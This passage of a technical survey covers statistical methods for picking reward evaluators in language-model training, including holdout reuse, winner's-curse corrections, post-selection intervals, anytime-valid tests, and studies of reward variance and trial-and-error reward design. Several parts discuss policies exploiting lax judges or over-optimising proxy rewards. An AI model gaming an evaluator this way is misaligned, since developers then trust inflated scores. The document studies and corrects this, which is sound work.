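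In tests with a target error of 0.1 and 95 percent confidence, Guess and Check beat the simpler methods with about 2,000 or more items. It certified about a hundred times as many answers as the best worst-case guarantee for Gaussian noise. In one run with 30,000 items and 40,000 questions, only four checks failed, and the certified margin was almost always less than twice the actual error. However, most questions in these tests did not depend on earlier answers. Difficult adaptive questions came only at positions 4, 9, 16 and so on, about 200 times in 40,000. A developer who reacts to every result may see more failed checks and wider margins.

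### What carries over to choosing an evaluator

These results limit the error that reuse adds to an estimate of the reference reward, which in turn limits the shortfall at each choice. If the average grades of all eight trained copies are within τ of their true values, the copy with the highest grade is at most 2τ worse than the best of the eight. In the example with 20 choices, 2τ is 0.214. The limit applies only to the copies the developer trained at that point. An early choice may have ruled out a sequence of evaluators that would have led to a much better policy, and the holdout contains no information about policies nobody trained.

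The theory also doesn't address whether the grades are correct. Every theorem compares the average grade on the holdout with the average of the same grades over the whole distribution. If a lax judge supplies the grades, both averages are too high, and adding noise or data won't correct this because the error is bias, not sampling error. In the earlier example, the exploitable judge gave the trained policy an average score of 0.675 when only 35 percent of its outputs were good. If the same judge graded both the training prompts and the held-out prompts, Thresholdout would find both averages near 0.675, confirm the figure and use none of its budget.

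The algorithm could be more useful with two different sources of grades. Dwork and colleagues note that their theorem holds for a first estimate from any source, not just an average over training data. A developer could therefore use the training judge's score as the first estimate and human grades as the holdout. In the example, the gap between the training judge's 0.675 and the human average of roughly 0.35 would far exceed a threshold of 0.04, and the algorithm would return a figure close to the human average. The random judge, which scored the same outputs at 0.48, would also fail this test. It would pass if the developer compared how much the scores rose during training instead of their levels, because its errors did not grow with training. Dwork and colleagues did not test this arrangement, and the guarantee would still cover only the human graders' opinion of the outputs.

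## Estimating the true gain after the evaluator has been picked

The guarantees for a reused holdout cover long sequences of choices and allow for the worst case. Many developers face a simpler problem. They have trained a policy against each of K evaluators, graded every policy once with a trusted reference reward, and picked the evaluator with the largest measured gain. They now want to estimate its true gain. The measured gain is too high on average, even if the grades are accurate, because picking the largest favors evaluators whose measured gains came out high by chance.

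### The winner's curse among ten evaluators

Suppose ten evaluators all produce a true gain of 0.03, and the developer measures each gain with a standard error of 0.02. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the largest of the ten errors will be 1.54 standard errors on average, or 0.031. The highest measured gain will therefore average about 0.061, twice the true value.

In practice the errors are rarely independent. The developer usually grades all ten policies on the same prompts and subtracts the same starting policy's average grade from each. If the starting policy happened to do badly on those prompts, all ten gains come out too high by the same amount. This shared error does not affect which evaluator the developer picks, so only the part of the error that differs between policies contributes to the winner's curse.

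| Evaluators compared | Best measured gain, independent errors | Best measured gain, half the error variance shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.041 | 0.038 |
| 4 | 0.051 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 0.061 | 0.052 |

Half is a realistic share for the individual part of the error variance. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scores better on a small set of questions. They found that the individual part made up 44 to 60 percent of the error variance. Shared error makes the winner's measured gain less biased but not more accurate, since all ten gains may still be too high or too low together.

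A similar bias arises with a single new evaluator if the developer keeps it only when the measured gain is positive. Suppose its true gain is −0.02 and the standard error is 0.02. The developer will keep it about 16 percent of the time. In those cases the measured gain averages 0.011, which is 0.031 too high, even though the evaluator makes the policy worse.

### The optimizer's curse and shrinkage

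James Smith and Robert Winkler stated the general result in a 2006 paper on decision analysis and named it the optimizer's curse. If every estimate is unbiased and a person always picks the option with the highest estimate, that estimate will on average be at least as high as the option's true value. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. The chosen option has an estimate at least as high as that of the truly best option and a true value no higher. Its overstatement is therefore at least as large as the error in the truly best option's estimate, which averages zero because the estimates are unbiased. The proof does not require independent or normal errors.

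The optimizer's curse is weaker when the options' true values differ, because the choice then depends less on luck. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) revises the figures for three options because a simulation error had understated the effect. Applied to three evaluators with true gains of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.05 and a standard error of 0.02, the revised figures imply that the developer picks the best evaluator 73 percent of the time and overstates the chosen evaluator's gain by 0.011 on average. The uncorrected figures imply an overstatement of 0.004.

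Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that the person has not necessarily made a bad decision. When all the gains are equally uncertain, picking the largest is still sensible, and only the estimate attached to it needs correcting. Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each measurement with a prior, meaning a view of how good such options usually are. For evaluators with equal standard errors, this gives

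corrected gain = m + w × (measured gain − m), where w = s² / (s² + σ²).

Here m is the average gain across candidates, s is the standard deviation of their true gains, and σ is the standard error. In the ten-evaluator example s is zero, so w is zero and the corrected gain is the average of all ten, about 0.03. If the true gains had a standard deviation of 0.01, w would be 0.2. The best measured gain would then average 0.064, and the corrected gain would average 0.037, which is also the winner's average true gain.

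Shrinkage can also change which evaluator is the best choice when some gains are measured more precisely than others. Suppose the prior has a mean of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.02. Evaluator A has a measured gain of 0.08 with a standard error of 0.04, and B has a measured gain of 0.06 with a standard error of 0.01. The corrected gains are 0.040 for A and 0.054 for B, so B is the better choice.

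Ben-Haim notes that the prior is hard to obtain. A developer can estimate s² by subtracting σ² from the variance of the measured gains, but with ten candidates the estimate is rough. Hu and Tang tested predictions of this kind by scoring the models' rewrites on 600 separate questions. They took the prior from a pilot study and looked at the first rewrites that the models kept.

| Questions used to choose | Measured overstatement (points) | Predicted overstatement (points) |
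|---|---|---|
| 16 | 9.1 | 9.0 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| 256 | 0.1 | 1.3 |

The agreement holds only on average, and predictions for single combinations of model and task were off by several points. In longer runs, where the models reused the same 16 questions, shrinkage removed most of the average overstatement but left errors of −8.5 to +5.8 points in particular settings. Shrinking towards the group average cannot remove an error that the whole group shares. The study supports the arithmetic but does not show how large the bias is in reward selection, because Hu and Tang's models chose instructions, not evaluators.

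### Intervals that allow for the choice

A corrected estimate still needs a margin of error. The ordinary 95 percent interval for a measured gain of 0.061 extends 1.96 standard errors on each side, from 0.022 to 0.100. Intervals calculated this way contain the true gain 95 percent of the time if the evaluator was chosen in advance. If the evaluator was chosen for having the highest measured gain among ten equally good ones with independent errors, they contain it 78 percent of the time, because all ten errors have to stay below 1.96 standard errors. Post-selection inference is the branch of statistics that corrects such intervals for selection.

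One approach is to make the intervals for all candidates correct at once, so that it doesn't matter which one the developer picks. *Valid post-selection inference* (Berk and colleagues, 2013) develops this approach for regression, where researchers choose which variables to include, and shows that the intervals remain valid however the choice is made, even informally. For ten evaluators, the simplest version is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5 percent error equally and gives each evaluator a 99.5 percent interval. Each interval extends 2.81 standard errors either way, so the winner's runs from 0.005 to 0.117. The correction works however the errors are correlated, but the interval is 43 percent wider than an ordinary 95 percent interval and still centres on the inflated 0.061.

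Simultaneous intervals can also be unreliable when the wrong candidate is chosen. In *Inference conditional on selection*, Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) simulated a choice among one good candidate and many worthless ones. Bonferroni intervals meant to contain the true value 90 percent of the time did so 98 percent of the time overall, but only 81 percent of the time when a worthless candidate was chosen. A developer who chose the wrong evaluator would then also have an unreliable estimate of its gain. Neufeld and colleagues therefore argue for conditional coverage, which requires the interval to contain the true value at the stated rate whichever candidate is chosen.

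Conditional methods estimate the true gain by considering how the winner's measurement would vary among only those datasets in which it wins. Lee, Sun and colleagues (2013), in *Exact post-selection inference, with application to the lasso*, derived this distribution for the lasso, a common method of choosing regression variables. It is a normal curve with part cut off. For the best of ten evaluators, the curve is cut off below the runner-up's score, since the winner must have scored at least that much.

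In the example, the runner-up scores 0.050 on average, so the interval for a winner at 0.061 runs from −0.076 to 0.098, more than twice as wide as the ordinary one. It extends so far down because a poor evaluator that narrowly beat the runner-up by luck would produce similar data. If the runner-up had scored only 0.010, the interval would be 0.018 to 0.100, almost the same as the ordinary one. Narrow wins are common enough that these intervals have infinite width on average, as Neufeld and colleagues report. The method also assumes that the errors are normal and that their covariance (how large they are and how they vary together) is known.

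The economists Isaiah Andrews, Toru Kitagawa and Adam McCloskey combined the two approaches in a hybrid method, which Zrnic and Fithian (2024) describe in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*. The method first uses a small part of the permitted error to build simultaneous intervals. It then applies the conditional calculation, assuming that the true value lies inside the winner's simultaneous interval. This keeps the final interval from becoming extremely wide. When the first step uses a tenth of the 5 percent, the hybrid interval in the example runs from −0.008 to 0.099. It is slightly narrower than Bonferroni's and sits lower, as it should for an inflated measurement. The hybrid method still relies on the conditional method's assumptions about the errors, and its intervals were wider than necessary in simulations reported in *Valuing Winners* (2026).

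Zrnic and Fithian's own method corrects only for candidates that had a realistic chance of winning. It works even if nobody knows how the errors are correlated, which makes it practical for policies graded on the same prompts. In the ten-evaluator example, all the candidates are close, so the method gives the same interval as Bonferroni. The interval narrows towards the ordinary one as the losing candidates fall further behind.

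The same theory shows which evaluators might truly be the best. With the Bonferroni correction, these are all the evaluators whose measured gain is within 0.112 of the winner's, which in the example would usually be all ten. When Zrnic and Fithian looked for the best model by win rate on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models by users' votes, they could narrow it down only to six models, or nine with Bonferroni. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) found that correcting leaderboard scores reduces their inflation but leaves nearly tied models hard to rank.

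### Keeping some evidence away from the choice

Sample splitting avoids the problem by having the developer pick the evaluator on half of the prompts and measure its gain on the other half. The winner's score on the first half is even more inflated, averaging 0.074, but the developer ignores it. The second half gives an unbiased estimate with a standard error of 0.028. The ordinary interval around this estimate is valid and has a width of 0.11, about the same as Bonferroni's, but it is centred on 0.03 on average.

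Choosing the evaluator on only half of the prompts makes the choice less reliable. If the true gains have a standard deviation of 0.01, the evaluator chosen on half of the prompts has an average true gain of 0.035, compared with 0.037 for one chosen on all of them. The developer can avoid this loss by choosing on all the prompts and then grading only the winning policy and the starting policy on the same number of new ones. This adds 18 percent to the grading, because only two of the eleven policies are graded again. The resulting interval for the true gain is 0.08 wide.

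Hu and Tang tried a small version of this check, scoring the first and latest instructions on 64 questions they had not used for selection. The check took about a tenth of a run's scoring budget, removed the average bias in the reported gain, and cut its typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points. They estimate that detecting a difference of a few points would take several hundred questions.

| Method | 95 percent interval in the example | Width | What it requires |
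|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary interval | 0.022 to 0.100 | 0.08 | An evaluator chosen in advance |
| Simultaneous (Bonferroni) | 0.005 to 0.117 | 0.11 | A complete list of candidates |
| Conditional | −0.076 to 0.098 | 0.17 | A written rule and normal errors with known covariance |
| Hybrid | −0.008 to 0.099 | 0.11 | The same as the conditional method |
| Half the prompts to choose, half to estimate | −0.025 to 0.085 on average | 0.11 | A choice that uses only the first half |
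| New prompts for the winner | −0.009 to 0.069 on average | 0.08 | Extra grading |

Data thinning allows a similar split when the developer has only the ten summary figures and no grades for individual prompts. Neufeld and colleagues describe the procedure for a normally distributed measurement Y with standard error σ. The developer draws random noise with a standard deviation of σ/2 and chooses the evaluator using Y/2 plus the noise. The remainder, Y/2 minus the noise, is independent of the first part, and doubling it gives an unbiased estimate of the true gain.

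For example, if Y is 0.061 and the noise happens to be 0.004, the developer chooses an evaluator using 0.0345 and estimates the gain as twice 0.0265, or 0.053. The interval is as wide as it would be if the prompts were split equally. The method requires knowing σ, and if the ten errors are correlated, the added noise must have the same correlations.

Both methods discard the information that remains in the part used for choosing. *Optimal Inference After Model Selection* (Fithian, Sun and Taylor, 2014) recovers it with data carving. The developer chooses using one part of the data, then estimates from all of it, conditioning on the first part having led to that choice. According to Neufeld and colleagues, carving is strictly more powerful than splitting. However, it needs a formula specific to the selection rule, and that formula can be hard to compute. A related method adds random noise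 to the measurements before choosing, then conditions on the choice made from the noisy measurements. Even a little noise makes the intervals much narrower than those from conditioning without added noise.

Zrnic and Jordan (2020), in *Post-Selection Inference via Algorithmic Stability*, use noise in another way, similar to applying differential privacy to a holdout. If the selection rule is random enough, which evaluator wins depends only weakly on the errors in the data. Suppose this dependence can raise the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^0.5, or 1.65. An interval calculated at the 97 percent level then still covers the true gain at least 95 percent of the time. In the example, the interval's width is 0.09. However, the noisy rule sometimes picks a worse evaluator.

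### Watching a training curve

These methods assume that the developer looks at the results once. But a developer who watches a training curve may stop when it looks good or switch evaluators when it doesn't. If the developer ran an ordinary 5 percent test at ten evenly spaced points as the grades came in, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 19 percent. Anytime-valid tests and intervals permit such monitoring because they remain valid when people stop or continue for any reason, as Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022) explain in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*.

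The tests use e-values, which *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains as a gambler's winnings from betting against a hypothesis. The game is fair if the hypothesis is true, so large winnings are evidence against it. Here the hypothesis would be that training has not improved the policy. At intervals during training, the developer draws a new prompt, and both the current policy and the starting policy answer it. A trusted grader picks the better answer without knowing which policy wrote it.

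The developer starts with an imaginary stake of 1, which grows by 20 percent each time the current policy wins and shrinks by 20 percent each time it loses. If the policy wins no more than half the time, the stake does not grow on average, and by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The developer can therefore check the stake after every answer and stop as soon as it reaches 20.

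If the current policy wins 60 percent of comparisons, this takes about 150 prompts on average. A fixed-sample test would need about the same number to detect the improvement four times out of five, although a sequential test can sometimes run much longer. The drawback is clearer for intervals. Under a standard formula that allows continuous monitoring, an interval extends at least about 3.04 standard errors either way, so the interval for a single evaluator in the example is 0.12 wide instead of 0.08.

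*E-values as statistical evidence* (2026) notes that a running product of such bets stays valid if each bet is fair given everything that came before, so earlier results may guide later training. But a developer who switches evaluators must also allow for the number tried. One way is to start a new stake for each evaluator and require the first to reach 40, the second 80, the third 160, and so on. This keeps the total chance of a false success to at most 5 percent, however many evaluators the developer tries. If ten evaluators train side by side, a threshold of 200 for each gives the same 5 percent limit and takes about 260 prompts per evaluator at a 60 percent win rate.

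Hu and Tang point out that picking the best of several candidates before testing it, or reusing test questions from one round to the next, removes the guarantee. Even a valid success shows only that the policy was better than the starting policy at some point during training. It may have got worse since then, so the final policy has to be graded separately.

### When nobody recorded the rule

People often choose an evaluator based on their impression of the curves. A developer might pick the second-highest of ten because its curve looks smoother, without having decided beforehand that smoothness mattered. Conditional, hybrid and carving methods then fail, because they require knowing which other datasets would have led to the same choice. Neufeld and colleagues say that an unrecorded, improvised analysis is unlikely to suit the full conditional method. Assuming afterwards that the developer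 would always have picked the highest score does not help, because the developer did not follow that rule.

The stability method fails too if the person saw the exact results, because nobody can say how strongly the choice depended on them. It would still work if the person saw only results with enough noise added. Shrinkage doesn't depend on how the evaluator was picked if the prior is right, but a prior estimated only from the evaluators the developer kept would be misleading.

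Simultaneous intervals remain valid even when the choice of evaluator is undocumented, provided the developer knows every candidate that was considered. This includes rubrics dropped after a brief look, which are easy to overlook. If the developer had considered 25 evaluators instead of ten, the lower end of the Bonferroni interval would fall from 0.005 to −0.001, and the data would no longer rule out a gain of zero. Splitting and thinning also remain valid, as long as whoever chose the evaluator saw only the part of the data meant for choosing. If it is unclear what that person saw or how many evaluators they considered, the developer can still grade the chosen policy and the starting policy on new prompts.

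## Experiments on training speed and reward quality

The methods in the previous section estimate how much a chosen evaluator improved the policy, but not how often fast training indicates a good evaluator. Two studies provide most of the direct evidence on that. One trains language models against different reward models and measures both speed and quality. The other looks at how people design rewards by trial and error for much simpler agents.

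### Reward variance and the minimum training time

Developers usually rate a reward model by its accuracy, the share of output pairs it ranks in the same order as the true reward. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that accuracy ignores how far apart the scores are. Reward variance measures this as half the average squared difference between the scores of two outputs drawn from the current policy.

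Their first theorem concerns the time t that training needs to raise the average of some reward by a given amount. It states that

t ≥ C / V^(1/3),

where V is the reward variance under the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts. The factor C depends on the size of the rise, the penalty for moving away from the starting policy, the maximum output length, and how strongly the network responds to changes in its parameters. Cutting the variance to an eighth doubles the minimum time, and cutting it to a thousandth multiplies it by ten.

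The proof starts from the gradient, which gives the direction and size of each update. If an evaluator gives nearly the same score to every output that the policy is likely to write, the gradient is close to zero. Razin and colleagues also show that low variance in these scores limits how fast the gradient can grow once training begins. The policy therefore barely changes for some time, and no reward can rise much during that time, including both the proxy reward and the true reward.

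The theorem shows that low variance makes training slow, but not that high variance makes it fast. *MMR1* (2025) shows that with REINFORCE, a basic training algorithm, the expected improvement on a prompt is at least proportional to the reward variance on that prompt. This guarantee applies to the reward used for training, not to the true reward. Both results hold even if the reward scores are wrong.

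The first theorem describes training without group normalisation. Group normalisation enlarges both small score differences and noise. Similarly, Razin and colleagues note that multiplying all the scores by a constant raises the variance but also magnifies the errors in gradients estimated from samples. In their preliminary experiments, this scaling did not change the results.

### A perfectly accurate reward model can be slow

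The second theorem compares two invented reward models for the same prompt. The first ranks every output correctly, but its scores all fall within a range of width 1/T. The variance of its scores is therefore at most 1/T², and the time to reach a given improvement in true reward grows at least in proportion to T. Since T can be any size, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow.

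The second reward model gives one good output a score of 1 and every other output a low score. It ranks those other outputs in the wrong order, so its accuracy is close to zero when there are many possible outputs. Training against it is still fast, taking time on the order of 1/π, where π is the starting policy's probability of producing the good output.

This second model ranks almost every pair of outputs incorrectly, but it gives its top score to a good output, which training then reinforces. If it had given its top score to a bad output, training would have moved towards that output just as quickly. The theorem shows that a fast, inaccurate evaluator can improve the true reward, but not that fast evaluators usually do. Razin and colleagues also prove a more general version in which slow and fast reward models exist at almost any level of accuracy.

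A third theorem shows that which reward model works better depends on the policy. Suppose two different outputs are both good, and each of two reward models rewards only one of them. A policy that writes the first output fairly often but almost never the second learns quickly from the first reward model. Its progress with the second can be arbitrarily slow, because that model gives nearly all of its outputs the same low score. The reverse is true for a policy that writes the second output fairly often but almost never the first. The two policies can start with the same average true reward, so the difference is not due to capability. Both theorems assume a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every possible output.

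Score differences matter much less if the developer doesn't train the policy. In best-of-N sampling, the policy writes N outputs and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. Only the order of the scores counts, and Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for this method. Consistent with this, *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that scores on its accuracy benchmark strongly predicted how well reward models worked in best-of-N sampling, while results in training also depended on whether the policy and the reward model came from the same model family.

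### Six reward models and one policy

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, as the policy. ArmoRM, a strong public reward model, supplied the reference reward in place of human judgement. They trained five reward models on ArmoRM's preferences, varying the share of training pairs that came from the policy's own outputs rather than from a public dataset of other models' outputs. They made a sixth by dividing ArmoRM's scores by 1,000 on half of the prompts, which kept every ranking correct but removed most of the variance.

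| Evaluator | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on other models' outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 0.660 | 0.630 |
| 75% | 0.616 | 0.656 | 0.732 |
| 50% | 0.555 | 0.640 | 0.758 |
| 25% | 0.438 | 0.616 | 0.754 |
| 0% | 0.314 | 0.587 | 0.762 |
| Accurate, with shrunken scores | 0.111 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

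To make the variances comparable, they put the scores on a common scale. For each evaluator, they scored 5,000 outputs from the starting policy, subtracted the mean and divided by the standard deviation. They then trained a policy against each evaluator three times, for six epochs, where an epoch is half a pass through the prompts.

After one epoch, reward variance correlated with the rise in proxy reward at 0.982 and with the rise in reference reward at 0.834. An average of variance and accuracy correlated more strongly with the rise in reference reward, at 0.940. Accuracy alone correlated negatively with both rises, largely because the set of reward models included a perfectly accurate one designed to make training slow.

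These correlations rest on only six reward models. The rank correlation between variance and the rise in reference reward was 0.714, and with six models an unrelated quantity would reach at least that value about 7 percent of the time. The five trained models also rank in the same order by variance as by accuracy on the policy's own outputs, so only the sixth, artificial model separates the effects of the two.

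Razin and colleagues repeated the experiment with a smaller policy, Pythia-1B, and several other changes. The link between variance and the proxy reward mostly held up, but the link with the reference reward was much weaker.

| Setting | Variance and proxy gain | Variance and reference gain | Variance plus accuracy, and reference gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.982 | 0.834 | 0.940 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.941 | 0.409 | 0.892 |
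| Pythia-1B, different scaling of scores | 0.936 | 0.279 | 0.808 |
| Pythia-1B, different source of reference reward | 0.887 | 0.391 | 0.732 |
| Pythia-1B, different data for the starting policy | 0.662 | 0.259 | 0.286 |

In the last setting, the five trained reward models had similar variances, from 0.685 to 0.755, so variance could explain little of the difference in their results. Across the table, variance predicts well how fast the proxy reward will rise, but it does not reliably predict quality unless the developer also knows something about accuracy.

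### The case for fast evaluators

The same experiment gives good reason to care about speed. The accurate reward model with shrunken scores raised the reference reward much more slowly than the less accurate models did. A developer choosing by accuracy would have picked that model and wasted most of the training budget.

In the first couple of epochs, training against a proxy raised the reference reward more than training against the reference reward did. The reference reward, ArmoRM, gave a weaker signal because its scores on the policy's outputs had a variance of 0.256, lower than that of any of the five trained reward models. For a short training run, a rule that selects a less accurate evaluator can therefore be right.

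The advantage did not last. With longer training against a proxy, the reference reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. Policies trained with accurate reward models also tended to reach a given reference reward while moving less from the starting policy. An evaluator chosen after a trial of one or two epochs could therefore be the wrong one for a longer run.

Other evidence counts against going back to accuracy alone. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the policy trained on it, and similarly accurate reward models led to different results. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) looked for benchmarks that predict how badly a reward model will be over-optimised. They found that a benchmark closely fitted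 to the degree of over-optimisation was worse at predicting some kinds of final performance, so they recommend using that degree as a tool for designing benchmarks rather than as the goal.

### The reward model that always looked fastest

A second set of experiments comes closest to comparing evaluators directly. Razin and colleagues took four public reward models and trained several policies against each. They chose them for their range of scores on RewardBench, the benchmark of labelled preferences: 90.9 for GRM-Llama-3.2-3B, 88.4 for GRM-Gemma-2-2B, 74.5 for RM-Tulu-V2-8B and 65.4 for RM-Gemma-2B.

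RM-Gemma-2B, the lowest scorer, had the highest reward variance and produced the largest gain in proxy reward for every policy, but it never produced the largest gain in reference reward. The table shows the six policies trained with the researchers' main algorithm. The gains are averaged over three runs and measured in standard deviations of the scores given to the starting policy's outputs.

| Starting policy | Proxy gain with RM-Gemma-2B | Reference gain with RM-Gemma-2B | Best reference gain, and its reward model |
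|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.474 | 0.108 | 0.176, GRM-Gemma-2-2B |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.583 | 0.094 | 0.167, GRM-Llama-3.2-3B |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.898 | 0.274 | 0.320, RM-Tulu-V2-8B |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.870 | 0.243 | 0.272, GRM-Llama-3.2-3B |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.339 | 0.101 | 0.124, GRM-Llama-3.2-3B |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.255 | 0.094 | 0.099, GRM-Llama-3.2-3B |

The researchers repeated three of these comparisons with group-normalised training, and RM-Gemma-2B again had the largest proxy gain each time. Across all nine comparisons, its reference gain ranked third of the four reward models in five and last in four. Some differences are small. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the gap of 0.005 is less than the variation between runs.

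RM-Gemma-2B correctly ordered 64 to 68 percent of pairs of the policies' own outputs, compared with 70 to 76 percent for the other three reward models. This moderate loss of accuracy was enough to make the largest gain in proxy reward misleading.

Razin and colleagues did not run any selection rules, but their published figures are enough to work out how different rules would have done. Each rule below picks one of the four reward models for each of the six policies in the table.

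| Selection rule | Average reference gain |
|---|---|
| Best available each time | 0.193 |
| Highest accuracy on the policy's own outputs | 0.180 or 0.187, depending on a tie |
| Highest RewardBench score | 0.181 |
| Smallest proxy gain | 0.174 |
| At random | 0.171 |
| Largest proxy gain, or highest variance | 0.152 |

Choosing the reward model with the largest proxy gain would have done worse than choosing one at random or choosing the one with the smallest proxy gain. The shortfall is 0.041, about a fifth of the best achievable gain.

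However, this result comes entirely from one reward model. Without RM-Gemma-2B, choosing the largest proxy gain among the remaining three gives an average of 0.181, slightly better than the 0.177 from choosing at random. This fits the earlier results for LASeR, which chose by training loss from a pool of strong reward models and did well. Choosing by speed seems fairly harmless when all the reward models are good, but it does not keep out a bad one and may favour it. Four reward models, only one of them bad, are too few to show how often that happens.

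They also don't show that RM-Gemma-2B was lax. Accuracy treats a wrongly ordered pair the same whether the reward model overrated the worse output or underrated the better one. The exploitable judge in the earlier example would produce this result, but other kinds of error could too.

### Later uses of reward variance

Later papers have extended the link between reward variance and training progress. *Learning from Failures* (2026) varied the reward variance in a controlled experiment with small policies. The gain in reward over the fine-tuned starting policy rose with the variance divided by λ, a setting that restrains how far training reweights the policy's outputs. This supports the claim that higher variance speeds up training. Like the theorem in *MMR1*, the result concerns only progress in the reward itself, so it doesn't show whether a high-variance evaluator is accurate.

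Some researchers treat variance as evidence that an evaluator is good. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) compares two ways of using a medical rubric. One combines all the criteria into a single weighted average, and the other trains on one group of criteria at a time, such as accuracy, completeness or communication quality. The paper reports that scores from the separate groups vary more than the weighted average, and presents this as a more discriminating training signal.

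Some increase in spread is expected when training uses one score at a time instead of an average. If five scores have the same variance and vary independently, their plain average has a fifth of that variance, because high and low scores partly cancel. Using separate scores avoids this cancellation, but it also keeps the judge's random mistakes, which would partly cancel in an average. As with random false passes, a wider spread therefore helps only if enough of it reflects real differences between answers.

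### Designing rewards by trial and error

People chose rewards by watching training long before developers used judge models. For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners from two large companies and two US universities, all of whom had designed a reward in the previous year. Twenty-two had refined their latest reward by trial and error.

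The survey also asked respondents what they looked at, allowing several answers. Eighteen watched the agent's behaviour after training and 15 plotted a performance measure over time. Only six plotted the score from the reward they were changing, which is the riskiest progress statistic discussed so far. Slow progress was a more common reason for changing a reward than visible exploitation. Thirteen said they had changed the reward because the agent's behaviour had levelled off at an unsatisfactory standard, while seven had changed it to close a loophole the agent was exploiting.

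Booth and colleagues wanted to know whether a reward chosen this way works only under the conditions of the trial. They call these conditions a learning context, meaning an algorithm, its settings and an environment. Let M(r, D) be the average true performance of agents trained with reward r in a set of learning contexts D. A reward r₁ is overfit to a smaller set D₁ if there is another reward r₂ for which

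M(r₁, D₁) > M(r₂, D₁) but M(r₁, D) < M(r₂, D).

r₁ performs better in the contexts that the designer tried but worse over the full range. Both comparisons use true performance, so this problem can occur even when the designer measures exactly the right thing. It is different from an exploitable error.

### One task, 5,196 rewards

The researchers tested this with a small simulated world called Hungry Thirsty. An agent spends 200 steps moving around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it becomes thirsty again at random. The true measure of success is the number of steps on which it isn't hungry.

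A reward in this world consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Booth and colleagues tried nine possible values for each number and dropped the combinations that obviously rewarded the wrong behaviour, which left 5,196 rewards. They trained ten agents with each reward using Q-learning, a standard algorithm, and added up the true measure over all of training. An agent that learns early gets a higher total, so the total reflects both speed and quality.

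They then changed one setting, trained all the agents again, and compared the two rankings of rewards using Kendall's τ. Kendall's τ is the share of reward pairs that appear in the same order in both rankings minus the share that appear in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

| Learning contexts compared | Rewards | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
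| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| Algorithms PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| Algorithms PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| Other four pairs of algorithms | 107 | −0.08 to −0.01 |

A τ of 0.07 means that a reward that beats another at a discount factor of 0.99 also beats it at 0.8 only about 53 or 54 percent of the time. The comparisons between algorithms used fewer rewards because the other algorithms take minutes to train a single agent.

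Some rewards ranked very differently when the discount factor or the learning algorithm changed. One gave an average total of about 12,600 with a discount factor of 0.99 and about 94,300 with 0.8, over 1,000 repetitions. Another averaged 232,055 with the DDQN algorithm and 107 with A2C. The researchers had picked out this second reward because the difference was so large. When they ran it 30 more times, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000, so the difference was real but selection had exaggerated it, as the winner's curse predicts.

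More encouragingly, rewards that add nothing to the task seem to transfer better, though not always. With the standard settings, the best reward was −0.05 for every hungry step and 0.5 for every fed one, regardless of thirst. This is the true measure multiplied by 0.55, minus 0.05. Every run lasts 200 steps, so neither change affects which policy is best. When the researchers tested this reward again with discount factors of 0.8 and 0.5, it did as well as or better than the rewards that had won there over ten trials. For PPO and A2C, the true measure was the best of the 107 rewards. At the higher learning rate, however, the reward that won with the standard settings reached only about 70 percent of the best reward's total.

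### Thirty experts and one hour

Booth and colleagues then gave the same task to thirty people, mostly doctoral students with experience of reinforcement learning. Participants had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for Hungry Thirsty. While an agent trained, the screen showed its true performance, its score under the participant's own reward, and a map of where it spent its time. Participants tried about four rewards on average. All but one added incentives to the true measure, even though every available algorithm could learn from it alone.

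Sixteen of the 30 participants submitted a reward that failed to encode the task. For at least one arrangement of food and water, the best policy under their reward did worse on the true measure than the best policy under the true reward. One participant's reward gave 1 for being fed and not thirsty, −0.35 for fed and thirsty, 0.3 for hungry and not thirsty, and −1 for hungry and thirsty. The best policy under this reward is to stay at the water for good, because the agent collects 0.3 on every step it spends drinking, even though the values seem to rank the states sensibly.

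Most participants (83 percent) ranked states by how good they were, and only 30 percent mentioned how rewards add up over time. Booth and colleagues consider this the main cause of the invalid rewards.

Some failures may have gone unnoticed by chance. The program placed the food and water at random for each new agent, and a third of the possible arrangements put them in opposite corners. Twenty-five participants' rewards were valid when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 were valid when they were in opposite corners. A participant who tried a reward only once had a two in three chance of not seeing the harder case.

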